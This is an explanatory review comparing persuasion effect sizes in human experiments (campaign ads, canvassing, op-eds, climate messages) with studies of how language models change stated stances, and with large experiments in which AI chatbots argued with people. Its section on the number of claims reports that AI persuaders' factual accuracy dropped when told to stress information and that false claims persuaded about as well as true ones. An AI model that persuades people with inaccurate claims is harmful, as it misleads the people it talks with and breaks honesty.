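# Comparing the size of persuasion effects on human attitudes and on language-model stances

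## What is being compared, and in what units

Persuasion researchers measure how far a message or conversation changes what someone thinks. Political scientists and psychologists have run such experiments on people for decades. More recently, computer scientists have begun to run them on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their results look very different. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) found that advertisements moved people's ratings of US presidential candidates by about one point on a 0 to 100 scale. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 shifted 54.7% of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion.

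The two figures, 1 and 55, are in different units. The advertising figure is a distance along a rating scale, averaged over thousands of people, most of whom may have stayed on the side where they began. The GPT-5 figure is the share of two-way choices on which the model ended up picking the other option. Converting a distance into a share requires knowing where the targets started. The two studies also differ in design, which affects what each number includes.

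### Attitudes and stances

An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, such as a policy, a candidate or a product. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, describes a common model in which an attitude is a weighted sum, A = Σ vᵢwᵢ. Each v is how well or badly the thing scores on one aspect, each w is how much that aspect matters to the person, and the weights add up to 1. One of Druckman's examples is a housing development that somebody expects to help the economy and harm the environment. If the economic score is +6, the environmental score is −4 and the two have equal weight, the attitude is +1. If a campaigner then gets this person to care more about the environment, so that the weights become 0.3 for the economy and 0.7 for the environment, the attitude falls to −1. This two-point shift moves the person from supporting the development to opposing it, even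 though they have learned nothing new about it.

For language models, "stance" is a useful, more cautious word. It means the position a model states when asked a question, whether or not any belief lies behind the answer. The usual definition of persuasion, which Druckman takes from the communication scholar O'Keefe, is a successful and intentional attempt to influence another's mental state. Applying that definition to a model assumes that the model has a mental state to influence, which is disputed. Geng and colleagues write about "stated beliefs" and add that these need not match whatever the model holds internally, which they did not examine. They point out that human survey answers have the same weakness, because people may adjust their answers to look respectable.

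The target is the person or model whose attitude or stance the persuasion is meant to change. The persuader is whatever is meant to change it, such as a canvasser, a thirty-second advertisement, or another model. In the debates that produced the 54.7% figure, two models argued opposite sides, and each was both persuader and target.

### Scale points, flips and standard deviations

Scale points measure movement along a rating scale, which this report always converts to run from 0 to 100. Coppock and colleagues used a five-point scale. It has four steps, so each step equals 25 points, and their average effect of 0.049 steps equals about 1.2 points. A flip rate is the share of positions that end on the opposite side from where they began, and on a 0 to 100 scale the border between the sides is 50.

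Suppose ten targets each move up by 10 points. If they all start at 45, they finish at 55 and the flip rate is 100%. If they all start at 10, they finish at 20 and the flip rate is zero, even though the persuasion was equally strong as measured on the scale. The mismatch between point shift and flip rate can be more extreme, as the last two rows below show.

| All ten targets start at | All ten end at | Average change in scale points | Flip rate |
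|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0% |
| 49 | 51 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 49 | 48 | 0% |

When every target moves up by the same amount, the flip rate is the share of targets who started below 50 by less than that amount. It therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions. If the targets are nearly undecided on the chosen dilemmas, a small shift will flip many of them.

Geng and colleagues also had their models give ratings from 0 to 100, and GPT-5's ratings moved 29.2 points on average in debate. That is much less than 54.7 but still far more than an advertisement achieves. If only one of the two figures is compared with the 1.2, it should be the 29.2.

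Coppock and colleagues also found that the advertisements shifted voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This result looks closer to a flip rate because a vote is a choice between sides, but it is a net figure. If an advertisement made 60 people in a thousand switch towards a candidate and 53 switch away, the net effect would be 0.7 points, although 11.3% of the group had changed their vote. Experiments that compare group averages report only the net change, while a flip rate counts every switch.

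A third unit, the standardised effect size, is the average change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread. A 10-point change is an effect size of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 20, and 0.25 if it is 40. Social scientists use this unit to compare studies with different scales, but for a model it is much less clear whose standard deviation to use.

### Two designs

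In most weeks of the 2016 campaign, Coppock and colleagues randomly assigned a sample of Americans to watch either one or two campaign advertisements or, as a control, an advertisement for car insurance. Everyone then answered the same short survey. Because assignment was random, the groups should differ on average only in the effect of the campaign advertisements. Other influences on opinion that week, such as a scandal or a televised debate, affected both groups, so they cancel out when the researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

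Geng and colleagues had the model answer a question, go through a debate, and then answer the same question again. Their protocol has no control group in which the model answers twice with no attempt at persuasion in between. The difference between the two answers therefore combines the effect of persuasion with spontaneous change, which would have happened anyway, and the protocol cannot separate the two.

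In people, spontaneous change comes from mood, from the news, or from reading a question differently the second time. A language model's answer can vary because the model writes its reply piece by piece, assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters. The model works from its context, which is all the text so far, including the earlier conversation. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, likens this to working memory, as distinct from the model's training data. Normally nothing else carries over from turn to turn. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer sends the full history with every request and may include earlier replies that the model never wrote. A "persuaded" model is thus the same model with more text in its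 context, and in a new conversation the argument is gone unless a memory feature brings it back.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely piece, does not quite remove the variation. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent one open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. They traced this to the load on the server. The number of requests it handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. The 80 texts were identical for their first 102 pieces, then differed in whether they said "Queens, New York" or "New York City", so this variation in wording doesn't show that a model's stance would vary too.

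Variation in the substance of answers can be much larger. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted the emoji in each tweet five times at a low temperature. The five answers did not all agree on over half of the tweets, although both models were highly consistent in mathematics. A low temperature therefore does not guarantee a repeatable answer. That rate of disagreement may not hold for questions about abortion or euthanasia, though, because several emojis may fit a tweet about equally well.

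Random variation in a model's answers can produce flips even without any persuasion. Suppose a model picks option A with a fixed probability p each time someone asks. Two independent answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% if p is 0.95, 32% if p is 0.8, and 50% if p is 0.5. A before-and-after study would count these differences as flips. Asking more questions would not remove them, because a spontaneous flip can only add to the count.

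Ratings can also show an effect without any persuasion, because random moves up and down do not always cancel under the scoring rule that Geng and colleagues use. The rule subtracts the first rating from the second and reverses the sign if the first was above 50, so a positive score always means movement away from the original side. Imagine a model that ignores every argument and answers 40 or 60 with equal chances. If it first says 40, its second answer will be 40 half the time and 60 half the time, for an average score of +10. The average is also +10 if it first says 60. The study would record a 10-point effect and a flip rate of 50% with no persuasion at all. The problem shrinks as the model's answers move away from the midpoint and disappears if they never cross it. Geng and colleagues ran each conversation with three random seeds, which makes the averages steadier but does not remove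 any such bias. It is therefore unknown how much of the 54.7% is spontaneous change.

Asking a model the same question several times before arguing with it shows whether its answer is already unstable. *Do language models have consistent moral views?*, an informal experiment on the Effective Altruism Forum, did this with ten yes-or-no dilemmas and three models, asking each question three times in separate sessions before introducing a counterargument. A fuller control, based on the car-insurance advertisement, would add ten rounds of irrelevant conversation before the second measurement, since a long conversation may itself change the answer. Studies of human persuasion need large random samples because the same person can't both see and not see an advertisement, but researchers can run a model through both versions from an identical starting point, as many times as the budget allows.

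### Why the comparison matters

Some people take the ease with which models change their answers as evidence about what models are. Set out in premises, the argument runs:

1. Language models easily abandon the positions they state.
2. Whatever abandons its positions so easily has no real goals or values.
3. People do not abandon theirs so easily.

The first two premises are enough to conclude that models have no real goals or values. The third is needed to defend the second. If people gave way to persuasion as easily as models do, premise 2 would imply that people have no real goals or values either, and most of us would reject the premise before accepting that. So the argument depends on models giving way more easily than people, and the figures of 1 point and 54.7% seem to show that they do.

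Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, come closest to making this whole argument. They define core beliefs as truths on which a person builds a view of the world and which usually resist debunking. They put models through branching adversarial conversations about science, history, geography, biology and mathematics. Most models failed to keep a stable worldview, and the more resistant recent ones still eventually gave up key commitments. Sokol and colleagues conclude that all current models lack a key component of human-level cognition. Their topics are largely factual, so applying the findings to goals or values requires a further inference.

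Others reach a similar conclusion because models are inconsistent even when no one has argued with them. MIT News reports that research on model values led Stephen Casper, a graduate student at MIT, to think that models lack a "stable, coherent set of beliefs and preferences" and are imitators deep down. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* quotes Jared Moore, who found models very inconsistent on controversial topics and said that "we shouldn't be ascribing these kinds of values to them." This inconsistency supports premise 1 less than it seems to, because a model could vary from run to run and still be hard to argue out of its usual answer, or give the same answer every time but change it when someone objects.

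Philosophers have mostly disputed premise 2. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider the objection that small changes of wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a unified goal. They call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires, and sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent whose aims last as long as the conversation. The second is that one goal, such as pleasing the user, may stay fixed while the model's statements change. In that case, a model that gives way to persuasion is still pursuing its goal, and its stated positions were never a good guide to that goal.

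They also discuss an opposing argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, that a belief must be something its holder can revise given strong counter-evidence, so a target that no argument could move would not have beliefs. If Helton is right, premise 2 has to be about change without good reason, not change as such. Neither a flip rate nor an average in scale points measures whether the reasons were good.

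## Advertisements, canvassing and written arguments tested on people

The premise that people do not easily abandon their positions rests largely on randomised experiments with political messages. In most of these experiments, the average shift is a point or two. In a few, it is above ten points, and about half of that remains a month later. The size of the shift depends a good deal on what the researchers ask about and how long they wait before asking.

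### Campaign advertisements

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested whether advertisements with small average effects have large effects when the right message reaches the right audience. Between March and Election Day 2016, they ran 59 experiments with 49 advertisements on 34,000 Americans, using the same sampling, questionnaire and analysis throughout. People answered immediately after watching. The effects varied little around the average of 1.2 points. Their standard deviation across experiments was about 1.8 points, so even an advertisement two standard deviations better than average would have moved ratings by less than five points. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, and attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones.

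*Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, a list of small corrections to the paper, reports that 91 to 96% of people in the campaign-advertisement groups said in the survey that they had seen a campaign advertisement, so viewers had not simply missed the message.

After the same corrections, the largest single weekly estimate is about 11 points, nearly nine times the average. Each weekly experiment had only one or two thousand participants, so some were bound to produce large estimates by chance. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck point out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results on favourability, readers would have seen four experiments, one with a large positive effect and three in which the advertisement backfired. Single published experiments on persuasion therefore deserve some suspicion, whether they are run on people or models.

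Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, avoided this problem by obtaining a complete archive. Campaigns in the 2018 and 2020 US elections had paid a company called Swayable to test their video advertisements before airing them, and the researchers analysed every test that met their criteria, whatever its result. The archive covers 146 experiments, over 500,000 respondents and 617 advertisements, all favouring Democrats. The control groups watched a public service announcement, for example about texting while driving. Respondents then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate from 0 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100.

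The average advertisement moved that rating by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Effects on favourability were slightly larger, at 2.6, 1.4 and 1.0 points. The 1.0-point effect is close to the 1.2 points from the 2016 presidential race, which is reassuring because the company, year and candidates were different. The 2018 figures are less certain because those surveys sometimes offered a "no opinion" option, which people in the control group chose more often. The main analysis dropped everyone who chose it, so the remaining groups were not quite alike. The estimates stayed fairly stable when Hewitt and colleagues handled these answers in other ways.

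They also had assistants code each advertisement for its tone, messenger, emotional appeals and factual content to test common theories of persuasion. Hardly any feature predicted success from one election to the next. The advertisements' effects typically differed by about half the average effect, but nobody could have predicted which ones would do well.

All these figures come from people who agreed to take a survey and were shown a video. Hewitt and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed an attention check. They expect much smaller effects on television audiences, which include people who are talking, looking at their phones or out of the room. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested advertisements outside a survey, in a randomised field experiment with more than 1.1 million showings. The estimated effect on the Democratic vote share, measured by precinct, was small.

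### Canvassing, telephone calls and mail

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments on canvassing, calls, mail and advertising with nine new studies of their own. The table gives the average effects in the existing experiments, in percentage points of support for the candidate or ballot proposal. The 95% interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

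| Type of contest and timing | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

In the first row, late contact in a general election wins over about one voter in 800, which Kalla and Broockman call "substantively zero". They describe the effects in primaries as clear, but the interval in the primaries row includes zero. The ballot measures are therefore firmer evidence that campaigns can persuade.

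Few of the earlier studies had measured face-to-face contact precisely. For the new experiments, a canvassing organisation first recruited voters into an online survey, which asked dozens of questions on many topics so that voters would not connect it with the later visit. Canvassers then knocked on their doors and followed either a persuasive script or a placebo script. Both scripts opened the same way, so Kalla and Broockman could compare only people who had come to the door. Canvassers using the persuasive script asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then argued for a candidate on that issue. Kalla and Broockman compared the two groups in a follow-up survey.

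In experiments measured in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the pooled effect was −0.005 standard deviations, or effectively zero. Combining the late-campaign studies with earlier ones on personal contact gave an average effect of 0.58 percentage points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

The canvassers were able to persuade voters in some elections. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, the same organisation's visits raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In the last week of the campaign the estimate was still nine points, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In a special election for the Washington state legislature, the organisation's visits raised support by six points at first, but most of that gain was gone after the vote.

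Kalla and Broockman explain the pattern by how much information voters already have. Close to a general election, people know each candidate's party and have heard most of the arguments they care to remember, so a canvasser can add little. In a primary, all the candidates share a party, and on a ballot measure there may be no party label, so an argument can influence voters more. A message can also have an effect months before a general election because nothing is competing with it yet, but the effect disappears once the campaign gets going.

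Canvassing in Ohio tested this explanation directly. Visits in late August and early September 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points, but the effect on those voters had disappeared by election day. Visits under the same programme closer to the election had no effect even at first. Kalla and Broockman found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with television advertisements for the politician Rick Perry, where an initial effect of about five points disappeared within a week.

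Voting in a general election is thus an unusually hard test of persuasion. The near-zero average effect is good evidence about partisan choices late in a campaign, but it doesn't reliably predict how much people would change their views on an unfamiliar moral dilemma, which is closer to what researchers often ask language models about.

*Durably Reducing Transphobia*, an earlier field experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), reported that canvassing had a lasting effect on prejudice against transgender people. In the method it used, known as deep canvassing, the canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences and invites them to consider someone else's, instead of reciting a case for a candidate. Voters had no party label to rely on in this case, so a lasting effect is compatible with the researchers' account of why campaigning late in an election fails. The result also suggests that the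 kind of conversation matters, but the two sets of studies differ in both subject and method, so comparing them cannot show which of these explains the difference in effect.

### Newspaper op-eds

Some of the largest effects come from newspaper opinion pieces. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) gave people one of five published op-eds, which argued for libertarian positions on the passenger railway Amtrak, climate change, a flat income tax, health care for veterans, or Wall Street. They recruited 3,571 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 2,181 "elites" such as journalists, congressional staff and policy scholars. The control group read nothing. Participants then answered questions on all five topics, except that the elites were not asked about climate change.

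On the main seven-point question for each subject, the op-eds moved the Mechanical Turk readers by 0.43 to 0.92 steps, or 7 to 15 points out of 100, with an average of about 11. The elites moved by about 7 points on average, and one of the four op-eds tested on them had almost no effect on the main question. On broader scales built from several questions, the average effect was 0.52 standard deviations for the Mechanical Turk readers and 0.28 for the elites, according to *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*. Readers of one op-ed hardly changed their views on the other subjects, so taking part in the study probably didn't just make people more libertarian in general.

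Reading an op-ed moved people roughly nine times as far as a campaign advertisement did. Several differences could account for this. The Mechanical Turk readers spent two to four minutes on a detailed argument, and the researchers chose questions that closely matched it. Few people have firm opinions about how to fund Amtrak, but nearly everyone had one about Donald Trump by autumn 2016. The smallest effect among the Mechanical Turk readers was on climate change, probably the most familiar partisan dispute of the five. None of the op-eds concerned abortion or any other issue on which many people have deep moral commitments, so the study cannot show whether such views would move as much.

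Here too, the participants had agreed to read what the researchers gave them. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby describe an older field experiment that sent households in Virginia either the *Washington Post* or the more conservative *Washington Times*. The choice of newspaper made little difference to what people knew or thought about political events, though people who receive a newspaper don't necessarily read any particular article in it.

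### Climate messages and donations

Much larger trials have since tested messages about climate change. A megastudy tests many messages at once and measures the same outcomes for each, so researchers can compare them fairly. Voelkel and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested the ten messaging strategies most cited in the academic literature on 13,544 Americans. The journal accepted the plan before they collected the data, which removes much of the temptation to report only the successes. Six of the ten messages shifted several environmental attitudes by 1 to 4 points. The effects varied little between parties, even for messages meant to appeal to one side.

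No message increased donations to environmental causes. Attitudes are easy to change in a survey, and Voelkel and colleagues take the result as a sign that short messages alone rarely alter behaviour that takes money or effort. That conclusion may be too general. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, studied public, political and financial action on climate directly. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that two of their messages led Republicans to take financial actions, which included donating and committing to divest. One message told people that collective action had worked before and that joining in could feel good, and the other was about protecting the purity and sanctity of the land. Because this result covers one party and a mixture of actions,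 it does not directly contradict Voelkel and colleagues' finding, but it leaves open whether the right message can increase donations.

### How much of the change lasts

Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, proposed a simple measure of decay. The persistence ratio is the average effect at a later measurement divided by the average effect immediately after the message:

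γ = β₁ / α₁

α₁ is the immediate difference between the treated group and the control group, and β₁ is the difference between the same groups later. If a message moves people by 10 points and the groups still differ by 4 points ten days later, the ratio β₁/α₁ is 0.4. The researchers do not show anyone the message again before the second measurement.

In 18 experiments that questioned people again after about ten days, Coppock found that an average of 44% of the effect remained, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. One of the 18 was the op-ed experiment, in which 52% remained after ten days and 50% after thirty. Nearly all the loss in that experiment came in the first ten days, so the effect did not keep halving every ten days, a possibility Coppock had considered.

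The persistence ratio varied widely between messages. Coppock's explanation treats an attitude as a weighted sum, as in Druckman's housing example. A framing message changes the weights by making some aspect of the issue more prominent, while information adds something new to be weighed. The campaigner in the housing example used framing, which lowered the attitude from +1 to −1. If the weights on the economy and the environment have moved partway back, to 0.45 and 0.55, ten days later, the attitude is +0.5 and the persistence ratio is 0.25.

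Suppose instead that the person learns that the site floods, scores this at −5 and gives it a weight of 0.4. (Coppock's version does not require the weights to add up to 1.) The attitude again falls by 2. Ten days later the flooding may seem less pressing, with a weight of 0.2, but the person still knows about it and half the effect remains. These numbers are invented, and the theory assumes that new considerations outlast changes of emphasis, which the experiments were meant to test.

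Coppock sorted the 18 studies by how long their effects were expected to last, and registered the predictions for ten of them in advance. The studies predicted to have the most lasting effects, whose messages mainly gave information, kept 58% of the original effect, compared with 34% for the middle group and 18% for the weak group. Messages presenting research on whether capital punishment deters crime kept 93% of their effect. No detectable effect remained when the message only framed gun control as a matter of public safety or individual rights. Studies with larger initial effects did not keep a larger share of them.

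The size of the gap depends heavily on the classification of one study, in which people learned what economists agree on about various policies. Coppock put it in the weak group, reasoning that it mostly signals which answer is correct, though it also sounds like information. Only 15% of its effect remained. Because its estimate was so precise, it contributes about 85% of the weight in the weak group's average. Without it, the published figures for the other five studies in that group average roughly 37%, slightly above the middle group. Counting it as information would lower the information group's average to about 46%, and that group's lead would shrink from about 40 percentage points to about 10.

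The 44% also describes messages that had worked initially. Coppock chose several of the studies because the originals had shown large, precise immediate effects. The immediate effect is the denominator of the persistence ratio, so an effect of one point with a wide margin of error would make the ratio unreliable. Effects in live campaigns seem to fade faster. The persistence ratio is about a third for the Washington canvass and about zero for the Ohio one. Coppock, Green and Porter also write that the effects of political messages fade quickly, citing *How Quickly We Forget*, a 2013 study by Hill and colleagues on how long persuasion by mass communication lasts. This may be because opponents answer a campaign's claims within days, whereas someone who reads a piece about Amtrak will probably hear nothing more on the subject for a month.

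### Repeated messages

A real campaign shows its advertisements many times, while most of these experiments deliver one message. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that campaigns may have cumulative effects that a single contact does not reveal.

The total effect of repeated showings depends on how the effect fades. Suppose each showing adds one point, and half of the accumulated effect fades before the next. The total then levels off at two points, where the loss between showings equals the gain from each one. If instead half of each showing's effect fades before the next and the other half is permanent, the total keeps growing and reaches 5.5 points just after the tenth showing. The op-ed results look more like the second pattern, while the Ohio results suggest that almost nothing would build up. Both calculations generously assume that the tenth showing works as well as the first.

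Measuring directly how the effects of repeated messages add up would take very large samples. With 34,000 people, the average effect in the 2016 advertising study was only about two and a half times its standard error. If a second advertisement added half as much as the first, detecting the addition equally well would take about four times as many people, or 136,000. Most of the small effects measured in people therefore come from brief exposure to persuasion, far less than the ten rounds of debate that Geng and colleagues gave GPT-5. The people watching advertisements or reading op-eds also had nobody to answer their objections, whereas a canvasser or an AI system can respond to them in conversation.

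### What an average says about one person

Ratings, like votes, can change in both directions and leave only a small net effect. An average shift of 1.2 points could mean that an advertisement moved 49 people in a thousand up one step on the five-point scale and had no effect on the rest, or that it moved 300 up one step and 251 down one step.

Democrats and Republicans did not respond to the 2016 advertisements in opposite directions, so large opposing movements between the parties do not explain the small average effect. In the op-ed experiment on Mechanical Turk, both groups moved towards the libertarian position, Democrats by about 10 points and Republicans by about 15. But opposing movements within each party could still have cancelled out.

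The persistence ratio has the same limitation. Coppock gives the example of a message that affects half the sample at first and only the other half ten days later. The average effect is the same both times, so the ratio is 1, even though the effect didn't last for anyone.

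## AI systems that argue with people

In experiments on language models, the persuader can usually answer objections, so the closest human equivalent is a conversation in which someone argues with the target over several turns. Canvassers have such conversations, but each one requires a trained person to visit someone's home. A chatbot can hold thousands under the same instructions, and researchers have recently used chatbots to run very large experiments on persuasion by dialogue. Participants have to read the arguments and write replies, so they also give them more attention than a television audience gives an advertisement.

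### The effect of one conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it. The positions covered 707 issues. Participants had to complete two turns (one message from each side per turn) and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes, although they earned nothing extra by continuing. They then rated the position again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

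The most advanced models of the time shifted people's attitudes by roughly 9 to 12 points. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 had the largest effect, at 11.8 points, while the effect of the smallest model in the study was 1.2. These averages include people who already agreed with the position and so had less room to move. Across all conditions, the average effect was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 among people who had initially disagreed. The researchers also used a statistical model to predict the 500 most persuasive conversations from the choice of AI model, instructions and training. In those conversations, the effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed.

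Reading a single message was enough to produce most of this effect. Participants who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved by 6.1 points, compared with 8.8 for those who had a conversation with the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their studies were smaller, and a difference of about three points is easy to miss without a large sample.

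It also does not depend on the persuader being an AI system. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss one of ten UK policies by text with either an AI system or a human, without telling them which. The conversations had a median length of six turns and 14 minutes. People in the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, so the comparison also removes any effect of simply having a conversation. Before-and-after tests on models often don't remove that effect.

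The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, fundraisers from a professional canvassing firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters later returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

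| Persuader | Average effect in scale points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

Even laypeople with no preparation had about four times the effect of a 2016 campaign advertisement. The fundraising canvassers' 6.9 points are also much larger than the near-zero effects that Kalla and Broockman found for canvassing late in a general election. The fundraisers were probably not much better at persuasion than the political canvassers, but they discussed policies instead of party candidates, with people the researchers paid to listen, who gave their second rating immediately afterward.

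Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also report something close to a flip rate. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. An average shift of 13 points can produce this many flips because opponents tend to move further than the average and some start just below the midpoint. These percentages also include any people who would have switched without the conversation.

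### The number of claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, most of them based on a theory of persuasion. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on deep canvassing did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. A chatbot has no experiences of its own to share, so this result does not show that deep canvassing fails on doorsteps. Giving the model information about the participant so it could tailor its arguments added only 0.4 points.

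The contest with human experts supports the same conclusion. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

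Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. That figure describes group averages, so the number of claims predicts any one person's response much less well. It also doesn't show why claims help. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

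Claims did not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, automated fact-checking rated 81% of claims as accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised information. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, because instructing a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. But participants did not penalise them much either. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied. That people changed their minds in these conversations is therefore poor evidence that they were responding to good reasons.

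### Presidential candidates

Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to an AI model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a US, Canadian or Polish national election. They mainly compared people who heard opposite cases. If each side's AI moves people two points toward its candidate, the two groups differ by four points, so the figures are not directly comparable with effects measured against a neutral control group.

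| Election | Candidate | Extra support among people who heard the case for that candidate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| US, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

The US participants also placed themselves on a scale from 0 for Harris to 100 for Trump. The follow-up analysis implies that the two groups ended the conversation just under 3 points apart on average, or about 1.5 points in each direction. That is only slightly more than the effect of a 2016 advertisement, although Lin and colleagues describe their effects as larger than those of typical video advertisements. Someone who already prefers Harris has little room to move towards her, and the shifts in preference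 came mostly from people who supported the other candidate.

Facts also mattered in Canada, where an AI arguing for Poilievre raised his support by 7.2 percentage points between the first and second questions, but by only 2.5 points when its instructions ruled out facts and evidence. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out in its summary, so these results may not carry over to a campaign in which voters don't know this or haven't agreed to listen.

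### What remains after a month, and after ten

Both Hackenburg teams questioned people again, the first after one month and the second after 5 to 10 months (median 10 months). The last column of the table gives the persistence ratio.

| Study | Persuasion | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Conversation with GPT-4o, 10 issues | 8.8 | 3.2 after 1 month | 36% |
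| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Conversation with GPT-4o, wider set of issues | 9.0 | 3.8 after 1 month | 42% |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Written message from GPT-4o, 10 issues | 6.1 | 3.0 after 1 month | 50% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Conversation with AI | 12.9 | 1.9 after about 10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Conversation with a human | 7.3 | 0.4 after about 10 months | 5% |

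A month later, the conversation with GPT-4o's lead over the written message had shrunk from 2.9 points to about 0.1, although a lead of one or two points is still within the margin of error. The extra persuasion from having the AI answer objections may therefore have been mostly temporary.

After about ten months, the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect, while that of the AI was small but distinguishable from zero. This follow-up included 2,782 people and was not originally planned. It suggests that the effect remaining after the first few weeks is not permanent. The op-eds in the previous section still had about half their effect after ten days and lost little more by the thirtieth. The AI conversations lost much more than half of their effect over a longer period, but they covered different issues, and the two experiments measured effects at different intervals.

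Lin and colleagues contacted their US participants again more than a month after the conversation and report that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained. This figure differs slightly from the persistence ratio because it estimates how much of each person's immediate change was still there later. That method gives more precise results than comparing the groups directly, but it relies on a correlation between two changes in the same person, and some of the first change may have had causes other than the conversation. The direct comparison put the remaining share at 26%, and the difference between the groups was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On voting intentions, nearly all of the effect remained for Harris and none for Trump, probably more because the follow-up sample was small than because of the candidates themselves.

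Changes in behaviour can fade as well. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The climate messages that Voelkel and colleagues tested had not raised donations, so conversations may be more effective than short messages, at least when the money is a small sum that people have just received. When participants got a new £1 bonus four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

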